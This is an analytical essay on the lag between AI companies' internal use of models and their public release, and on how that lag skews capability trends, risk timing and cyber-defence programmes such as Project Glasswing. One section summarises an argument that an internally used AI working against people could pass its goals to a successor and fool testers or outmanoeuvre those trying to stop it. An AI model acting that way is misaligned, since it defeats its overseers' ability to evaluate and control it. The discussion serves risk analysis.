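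**GPT-4.** OpenAI's staff used GPT-4 for roughly six months before its launch on 14 March 2023, according to Delaney and colleagues. OpenAI announced the model and opened public access on the same day, so the choice between those two events doesn't change the lag. But OpenAI did not declare the API generally available until 6 July, 114 days later, and using that date would lengthen the lag to nearly ten months. The starting event matters less here, because counting from August 2022, when OpenAI finished the main stage of GPT-4's training, would give about seven months to the launch.

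OpenAI said only that staff had GPT-6 Astra "weeks before launch". If they had it 28 days before, the lag was 28 days for the first organisations, 29 for paying subscribers and 33 for customers of Amazon's Bedrock. Free users still had no access on 30 October, so their lag was at least 85 days. The measured lag could therefore triple depending on who counts as "the public".

**Claude 3.5 Sonnet.** Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in early 2025 that the company had trained "Sonnet" 9 to 12 months before. Anthropic had released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one about seven months before he wrote and the other about three. The wait from training to release was 2 to 5 months if he meant the older model, or 6 to 9 months if he meant the newer one. Neither range gives the lag from internal use to release, because staff can start using a model before its training ends, as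 they did with Mythos Preview.

These figures aren't a sound basis for ranking the companies' caution, because they start and end at different stages. GPT-4's six months end with a public launch, while Mythos Preview's 42 days end with access for about 50 chosen organisations. The figures for Sonnet don't start with internal use.

### What delays do to a capability trend

Release dates also affect estimates of how fast AI is improving, because researchers usually plot a model's ability against the day it came out. The best-known example is METR's time-horizon chart, which *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report. Plotting the same models by the date their developers began using them internally would move them to the left.

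Whether that changes the trend depends on whether the delays change over time. Suppose that ability rises in a straight line:

**C = a + b*t***

Here *t* is the date when staff get a model, in years, and C is its ability. For time horizons, C is the logarithm of the horizon to base 2, so *b* is the number of doublings a year. If the public gets every model L years after staff do, the public date is *p* = *t* + L. Substituting *t* = *p* − L gives:

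**C = (a − bL) + b*p***

An equal delay for every model moves the line to the right but doesn't change its slope, *b*, or the doubling time. Even so, if horizons double every four months and the delay is always three months, the best public model has a horizon about 40% shorter than the company's best internal model.

Now suppose the delay grows by *g* years each year, starting from L₀. The public date is then:

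***p* = *t* + L₀ + g*t* = (1 + g)*t* + L₀**

Solving for *t* and substituting it into the first equation gives:

**C = a − bL₀/(1 + g) + [b/(1 + g)]*p***

The measured slope is the true slope divided by 1 + *g*, where *g* is the yearly change in the delay, measured in years. If the delay grows by about 37 days each year, *g* is 0.1, the measured slope is 91% of the true one, and a doubling time of 4 months looks like 4.4 months. If the delay shrinks at the same rate, *g* is −0.1 and the doubling time looks like 3.6 months, so progress looks faster on the public chart than it is.

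A 10% error is large compared with some of the other uncertainties in METR's trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend after allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons of individual models were much less stable, and a systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects all models in the same proportion moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope, just as an equal delay for all models moves it sideways.

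Errors that grow over time are more troublesome in either direction. METR (2026) explained in a March note that fixing a modelling mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had affected earlier ones less. A correction like that lowers the right-hand end of the line and makes it less steep, as a growing delay does.

The straight line is an approximation. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were barely more difficult than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A change in the slope between those periods could come from the scale rather than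 from delays.

The formula also shows how much of an apparent acceleration could come from changing delays. In November 2026, METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). For shrinking delays to produce a factor of 1.9 in a chart of release dates, 1/(1 + *g*) would have to equal 1.9, so *g* would be about −0.47. Delays would have to shrink by nearly six months every year. A company that started with a six-month delay could keep this up for only 13 months before it had no delay left.

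Shrinking delays could more easily account for a smaller acceleration. METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9 under different choices of analysis, and delays that shrank by only 33 days a year would produce a factor of 1.1. Outsiders can't recheck the whole assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

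Real delays vary irregularly. If the variation is random, it flattens a standard fitted line, and the effect is much larger over short periods. The measured slope is roughly *b* × V/(V + D), where V is the variance of the internal-use dates and D is the variance of the delays. If the delays have a standard deviation of 0.1 years, D is 0.01. For models spread evenly over two years, V is 0.33 and the slope falls by only 3%. Over six months, V is 0.021 and the slope falls by about a third.

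### The doubling time between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview

When a trend is based on only two models, the choice of date can change the answer several-fold. One example is the forum estimate of a 5.7-fold jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. It came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems on which Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% and Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. The participant who made the estimate converted these scores into horizons of 6 hours and 34.4 hours.

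A 5.7-fold jump is about 2.51 doublings, so the doubling time is about 24 days using the partners' date and 49 days using Fable 5's launch. Mythos Preview's internal-use date, 24 February, is only 19 days after Opus 4.6's release on 5 February, so using that date shortens the doubling time to about 8 days.

The 8-day figure is the least defensible because it compares the day the public got Opus 4.6 with the day staff got Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff presumably had Opus 4.6 before the public got it on 5 February. If they had it *x* days earlier, the gap between the two internal-use dates is 19 + *x* days. The doubling time would rise from 8 days to about 20 if *x* were 30, and to 24 if *x* were 42.

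The other figures have the same fault to a lesser degree. The 24-day figure uses one public date and one partner date. The 49-day figure uses two public dates, but the 5.7-fold estimate is for Mythos Preview, while the June date is for Fable 5.

The size of the jump is at least as doubtful as the dates. The participant who calculated it hadn't previously published the method, because nobody knew the highest score a model could realistically get on the benchmark. Near that limit, a small change in the score produces a huge change in the estimated horizon.

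METR measured the horizons directly and found a much smaller difference. It estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for the early version of Mythos Preview, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by METR researcher Cotra (2026), gives METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

Going from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 16 is only 0.42 of a doubling. But partners didn't receive the early version. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* predicts a horizon of 40.3 hours for the version Anthropic launched in April, which would be 3.4 times Opus 4.6's. It also cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute that found a substantial gap between the two versions in cybersecurity.

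| Estimated jump from Opus 4.6 | Doubling time with 24 February | With 7 April | With 9 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7-fold, from the programming benchmark | 8 days | 24 days | 49 days |
| 3.4-fold, predicted for the April version | 11 days | 35 days | 71 days |
| 1.33-fold, from METR's estimates | 46 days | 147 days | 299 days |

The figures in the bottom row are upper limits if Opus 4.6's horizon was 12 hours, since METR put the early Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The choice of date changes the doubling time by a factor of about 6.5 within any row, and the choice of estimate changes it by a factor of about 6 within any column. Depending on both choices, the doubling time ranges from just over a week to almost ten months.

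Some of these combinations make little sense. The 11-day figure, for example, uses 24 February as the date for the April version, which did not exist yet. METR's result applies to the early version, so 24 February is the natural date for it, but using that date again requires an internal-use date for Opus 4.6.

METR's results could not rule out that the two models were equally good, because its interval for Opus 4.6 contains its entire interval for Mythos Preview. The overlap somewhat overstates the uncertainty about which model is better, since both attempted many of the same tasks and some errors would affect them equally. Still, METR (2026) stressed in January that its error bars should be taken literally, after readers had drawn conclusions that the evidence didn't fully support.

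The ranges are wide because METR has few very long tasks. Cotra adds that METR often has to guess how long those tasks would take a person, instead of timing someone. METR warns on its page that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the estimate for Mythos Preview begins there.

The rate of progress also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which includes a threshold for AI that speeds up research enough to compress two years of progress into one. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores had been rising by about 13.6 points a year up to Opus 4.6, and Anthropic placed Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above that trend. If Opus 4.6 was on the trend, Mythos Preview scored about 8 points higher than Opus 4.6, a gain that would have taken about 217 days at the earlier rate.

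That gain is about 3.6 times the old rate if spread over the 61 days to 7 April, but about 1.7 times if spread over the 124 days to 9 June. The choice of date therefore determines whether the jump was more than twice as fast as the old trend. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold because it attributed the extra gains to causes other than AI-accelerated research, though it said it held this conclusion with less confidence than for any earlier model. Two models would be a poor basis for such a decision whichever date Anthropic used.

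### Models that are still unreleased

The average lag is too short if it includes only released models, because the models with the longest waits are the most likely to be missing. Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends before every patient has recovered, because they know only that the remaining patients took longer than the study lasted.

The standard correction is the Kaplan–Meier method, which includes each unreleased model in the calculation for as long as it has been observed. Suppose a company has five models, A to E. It released A after 30 days of internal use, C after 60 and D after 120. It has not released B, which staff have been using for 45 days, or E, which they have been using for 200.

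The average lag for the three released models is 70 days and the median is 60. Counting B and E as released today would raise the average to 91 days, which is still too low because neither model has been released yet.

The Kaplan–Meier method instead works out the share of models still unreleased after each number of days. At each release, it multiplies the previous share by the fraction of waiting models that remain unreleased:

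| Days of internal use | What happens | Models waiting until then | Share still unreleased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Company releases A | 5 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 45 | Observation of B ends | 4 | 80% |
| 60 | Company releases C | 3 | 80% × 2/3 = 53% |
| 120 | Company releases D | 2 | 53% × 1/2 = 27% |
| 200 | Observation of E ends | 1 | 27% |

B counts among the waiting models on day 30 because it had waited at least that long. It is no longer counted after day 45 because its later outcome is not yet known. The share of models still waiting first falls below half on day 120, so the corrected median is 120 days, twice the median for released models alone.

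We can't calculate the full average wait because E's could last another week or several more years. We can still calculate the average number of days a model waits within the first 200, which is the area under the curve: 30 × 1 + 30 × 0.8 + 60 × 0.53 + 80 × 0.27, or about 107 days.

Applying the method to the real announcements in this section has a smaller effect. Adding Mythos Preview and Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth to the five products in the earlier table raises the median wait from announcement to public access from 93 days to 117. Behemoth was still unreleased a year after its announcement. The median is the same whether the observation of Mythos Preview ends on 9 June, when Mythos 5 replaced it, or continues after that. The seven cases are still hand-picked, and correcting for unreleased models does not change how they were chosen.

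Recent models create a related error. Among models that staff began using in the past 60 days, every completed lag will be under 60 days, because the longer ones have not finished. A chart of completed lags will therefore seem to show companies releasing models sooner, even if the true lags have not changed. Someone who put this false decline in lag into the slope formula would get a negative *g* and wrongly conclude that public charts exaggerate progress.

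The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that an unreleased model has the same chance of release as any other model that has waited as long. Companies may hold back the models they consider most dangerous, which would break that assumption and make even the corrected median too short.

A cancelled model also needs different treatment, because it will never be released. If the company had permanently cancelled B on day 45, B should still count as unreleased instead of dropping out of the calculation. Two of the five models would then remain unreleased after day 120, or 40% instead of 27%. But a company can reverse a cancellation, as OpenAI did with o3, so a researcher might reasonably report both results.

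No method can correct for models that outsiders have never heard of, and capability charts have the same gap. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presented METR's latest evidence on models' research abilities, which came from evaluations of public models. Models can also drop out of a chart after their release. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because the public could no longer use some of the others.

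### How to report a lag

A report of a release lag should name the events that start and end the count. "Mythos took 105 days" omits both. A better version would be "Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview 105 days before the public got Fable 5, a different model," which shows that the figure covers two models.

A comparison should use the same kind of event for every model. If the internal-use date is known for one model and not for another, the comparison should use the public access date for both, even though that means ignoring a precise date. A model with no public date, such as Mythos Preview, should stay in the comparison as unreleased. Using its partner date instead would make it look as if the public had received the model.

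The report should also give a range if more than one date is defensible, and use that range in any calculation based on the date. If staff used a model for 28 to 35 days before partners got access, and the public got access 10 days after partners, the lag from first internal use to public access is 38 to 45 days. Writing "about 40 days" would hide the week of uncertainty about when staff began using the model.

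Dating both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview by the same kind of event rules out the 8-day and 24-day figures for the doubling time between them. Only the June date measures from public access to public access, and it needs a note that Fable 5 stands in for Mythos Preview. With that date, the three estimates of the jump give doubling times from 49 to 299 days.

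## Which date suits which question about risk?

A question about risk is usually about what some group of people could do, so the right date is the day that group could first do it. Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview in their research from 24 February 2026, but an ordinary criminal could never buy access to it, so no single release date suits questions about both.

| Question | Date to use | What could make it earlier |
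|---|---|---|
| When could outsiders know that a capability existed? | Announcement or system card | A leak |
| When could outsiders check it? | First access for evaluators or partners | Published work that experts can verify, such as a proof |
| When could strangers misuse it? | Public access | Theft of the weights |
| When did most people meet it? | Free or cheap access | A popular free product that contains the model |
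| When could it speed up the developer's own research? | Internal use | Use by a small team before other staff |

### Knowing about a capability and checking it

Outsiders could have known about Mythos Preview before Anthropic published its test results on 7 April. *Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (Tauschek, 2026) reports that the company accidentally exposed more than 3,000 internal files on 26 March, some of which revealed that Mythos existed. The exposure came 30 days after staff got the model and 12 days before the announcement.

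The direction of progress in AI cyber capabilities was predictable without an announcement, but the timing was less so. In testimony on AI and security, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, described the latest capabilities as part of a trend nearly two years old that "should not have come as a surprise". However, Epoch AI put the April version of Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend.

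A system card contains the developer's own results, which readers cannot check. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier doubted Anthropic's results. He rejected the common view that Mythos finds software flaws better than other models do, and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details.

Only people with access could test that. The UK AI Security Institute published its evaluation on 13 April, six days after the announcement. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could solve a year earlier. On ExploitBench, the model scored 57.2, against 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8. These tests mostly measure how well a model exploits flaws, so they don't settle Schneier's claim about finding them. Mozilla reported that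 it fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

The date evaluators got access is the better one to use if the question is when the public could learn the result of a check on the model. Partners could judge the model for themselves, but they had to keep most of the software flaws they found secret until they had repaired them. Software companies customarily wait up to 90 days before disclosing a flaw, so for months the public had mainly total counts of flaws and a few examples.

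### Misuse, everyday effects and the developer's own research

The date of public access suits questions about misuse because, until then, the developer picks the users and can keep most criminals out. Safeguards can delay the relevant date for a particular kind of misuse, as Fable 5's classifiers did for cyberattacks. In that case, the relevant date is when the public could first get Mythos-level hacking ability from any developer, either by defeating Fable's safeguards or by using a rival's model. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the think tank CSIS, says that by most assessments China either already has similar models or will develop them in slightly less than a year.

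A thief could take a model's weights as soon as the company has trained a useful version, long before release and perhaps before most staff have used it. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Delaney and Acharya (2025) point out that a country trying to catch up has good reason to steal a model while it is still internal, since a released model is already months old. They mention a security scale from the research organisation RAND, on which level five should withstand the world's best attackers. Google's document for Gemini 2.5 claimed alignment with level two.

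Accidents can also involve unreleased models. One of the three Claude models that reached real systems during Anthropic's security tests was an internal research model.

For effects on schools, jobs or everyday fraud, the best starting point is the date when free or cheap access begins. The public's response to ChatGPT seems to have surprised even the people who had worked on it, who could use it before anyone else. By the end of October 2026, free ChatGPT users still had no access to GPT-6 Astra. A study of Astra's effect on teenagers' homework that started on launch day would therefore include weeks in which few teenagers could use it.

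None of these dates suits questions about risk from the developer's own research, because a model can speed up that research before it has any customers. Counting from public release would leave out any months of such use that came earlier. Stix and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which a company whose AI does some of its researchers' work gets further ahead, then builds a better AI that does more of the work. Delaney and Acharya add that a flaw in such a model, or a saboteur's change to it, could pass into the models it helps to build.

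### How much do insiders know early?

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck, who writes for the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimates that insiders are about two and a half months ahead. Buck compared a job at a leading AI company, with all the private information its staff normally get, to a crystal ball showing everything Buck would learn as an outsider over the next *n* months. The two seemed equally useful for making AI go well when *n* was 2.5. The company employees Buck asked gave a similar median answer.

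The estimate is a judgement about the value of information, so it can't be used as a release lag. Much of what insiders know never gets a release date. Buck thinks the most important part is how companies train their models to behave well, what goes wrong and how they fix it. Buck ranks early knowledge of new models' abilities second and technical advances in how models work last.

The advantage on abilities alone used to be larger. OpenAI kept its work towards o1, its first reasoning model, secret for about ten months before releasing the model in September 2024. Buck notes that outsiders could read test results for Mythos Preview "one month" after internal use began. Based on the dates, the gap was 42 days, still well short of two and a half months.

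The figure would be higher for most people because they rely on published news, while Buck talks to AI company staff all the time and hears rumours. Even employees don't know everything, since companies keep some projects secret from their own staff, and an employee of one company has to wait for news of the others like anyone else. If progress speeds up, more will also happen during a lag of two and a half months.

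Buck expects competition to shrink the advantage at first, because a company that holds back a good model for long risks being overtaken. The advantage could start to grow if one company's AI speeds up its research so much that the company no longer fears being overtaken.

Researchers disagree about whether companies would then stop releasing their best models. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Of the 20 who clearly addressed the question, ten expected internal use only, four expected public release and six gave mixed answers, such as that it would vary by company. Of all 25, 17 expected companies or governments to reserve such systems increasingly for themselves, which is a weaker prediction because a company can reserve more of its models and still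 release some.

The most common reason for expecting secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was that a released model would help competitors. Ten participants mentioned scarce computing power, and one suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research that would otherwise cost $1 million in salaries. Ten participants gave the need for revenue and investment as a reason against secrecy, and seven thought governments might stop companies from keeping such models to themselves.

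Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and most did not take part, so the sample may be unusual. The team also used Claude to sort the answers into categories. Events since the interviews best fit the mixed answers, as Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, then sold the public a model of similar strength but restricted its use for building frontier language models.

### The case against delaying only public release

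If the gap between insiders and the public is itself dangerous, holding a model back can do harm. A writer for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, makes this case in *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026). The argument concerns AI systems that could do most of a company's research:

1. The company uses the system internally to build a more capable successor.
2. The system's goals shape the successor's goals. If it is working against people, or for only a few of them, the successor probably will be too.
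3. The company tests the successor before public release, but by then the successor may be able to fool its testers or outmanoeuvre anyone trying to stop it.

On this view, a safety check before public release comes one generation too late. Delaying release also leaves the public and most officials unaware of what AI can do, concentrates power in the company, and denies outside safety researchers the best tools. The writer therefore recommends delaying public release only if the company also slows development and internal use. For models close to automating AI research, the writer even suggests releasing them publicly before the company uses them for its own research, which would make the release lag negative.

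The writer guesses that partner access doesn't solve the problem because it misses most of the benefits of public release, but gives no evidence for "most". Partners and selected researchers could get some of those benefits, but in the writer's view only full release would show the range of what a model can do and make people widely aware of it.

The post's main example depends heavily on which date counts. The post appeared about four months after 24 February and described Anthropic as voluntarily withholding Mythos for "4 months and counting". By then Anthropic had launched Fable 5, and the US government had forced it offline. The post mentions Fable but treats it as a separate case.

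| What would end the wait | Anthropic's wait | Position in late June |
|---|---|---|
| Public access to Mythos Preview itself | Four months and counting | Unreleased |
| Public access to similar ability for ordinary work | 105 days | Public for three days, then offline |
| Public access to similar ability for cybersecurity or building frontier models | Four months and counting | Fable's safeguards had blocked it even while Fable was on sale |

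The first row is a poor measure of harm because, by that count, the wait would still be growing, although the public has had Fable 5 since 1 July. The second row is more relevant to the worry that people don't know what AI can do.

The third row fits the post's main concern better, because that concern is about AI research. By that measure, Fable's launch did little to narrow the gap. A claim that Anthropic was withholding Mythos-level help with AI research would have been easier to defend than the post's claim that it was withholding Mythos.

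The writer concedes that a delay probably reduces catastrophic misuse in the near term, but thinks the risk from Mythos-level models is low anyway. The writer considers the effect over one to five years unclear, because wider release also lets more defenders prepare and avoids a sudden jump in what the public can do.

The strongest objection may be that public release helps rivals, who can use a model for their own AI research or copy some of its ability by distillation. That speeds up the whole field and shrinks the leader's head start. The writer calls this plausibly the biggest downside and suggests safeguards like Fable's as a partial remedy. But those safeguards also preserve the gap the writer warns about, because a company can't fully share a model's research ability with outside safety researchers while keeping it from competitors unless it starts choosing its users again.

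Delaney and Acharya take a more hopeful view of delay, calling the time before public release an "adaptation buffer" for defenders. Anthropic used it in roughly this way with Project Glasswing.

### What Project Glasswing achieved

Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about six weeks of its launch, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

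Those are the participants' own numbers. Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, instead used public records of software flaws to compare 13 Glasswing firms with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from its models. The comparison covers October 2025 to September 2026 and uses this equation:

**log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access**

N is the number of flaws disclosed in a firm's products in a month. The firm effect accounts for some firms always disclosing more than others, and the month effect accounts for changes that affect every firm. β measures the extra growth at firms with access. Mosk estimated β at 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.19, disclosures rose by roughly 120%, or about 36 more flaws per firm each month.

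Chinese firms follow different disclosure rules and are mostly smaller, so Mosk also compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large firms from other countries. The estimate fell to 0.339, which corresponds to an increase of about 40%, and the statistical evidence was weaker. That comparison had to stop in May because some of the 26 may have joined the project after that. The difference between the Glasswing and Chinese firms was fairly small in the first two months of access, so the shorter period may explain much of the lower estimate. The later months don't test Mythos Preview alone, because partners could also use Mythos 5 from June.

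Disclosures by Glasswing firms had already nearly doubled in March. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that many partners had been using the model "for several weeks", which explains the increase. Those partners therefore waited at most 42 days, the time between internal use and the announcement.

Finding more flaws did not slow repairs, at least for flaws that became public. Vendors fixed flaws reported through one large disclosure programme about as quickly as before. Firms outside the project may also have benefited. Independent researchers who had specialised in Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms, though part of the decline may continue an earlier trend.

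It is less clear whether anyone became safer. The share of Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds from 1.4%, relative to the Chinese firms. But the number of exploited flaws did not measurably change, so the share fell mainly because the firms disclosed many more flaws that nobody was attacking. Mosk's data rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall. A benefit could still appear later, since attackers had probably prepared many of the summer's attacks before April. Mosk also couldn't observe whether users installed the repairs.

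Repairs have gone much more slowly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers and knew they had patched 629, about one in eight. The security company VulnCheck counted only 217 marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and called the result a "staggering failure" in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) replies that outsiders can count only the open-source work, because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco may quietly repair their own products.

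Both are right about part of the record, but the open-source numbers are weak evidence about partner access. Anthropic ran those scans itself, with several Claude models, and could have done so without giving Mythos Preview to anyone else. The numbers are better evidence of how slowly people can check and repair the flaws a model finds. In October, Anthropic wrote in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. A longer delay before public release helps defenders only if they use it to finish repairs.

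Weaker public models can also help defenders. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security tool for its business customers, those customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws. They had the advantage of fixing their own code, so comparing them with open-source volunteers is unfair to the volunteers. Still, the patches support the AI Futures writer's point that wider access brings in more defenders.

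Glasswing can't settle the dispute over delay. The results support giving defenders a strong model early, but attackers had no authorised access to Mythos Preview throughout Mosk's study, so the results don't show how much worse things would have been if Anthropic had opened the model to everyone in April. They also concern only software security, whereas the AI Futures argument is mostly about who controls AI research and how much the public knows.

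The value of a head start also depends on how many flaws remain. Security expert Alex Stamos told Platformer that, on an optimistic view, there is a "huge but finite pool of flaws". If so, defenders could use a few months of early access to permanently remove many of them. If each stronger model instead finds flaws the last one missed, defenders will need a new head start before each launch.
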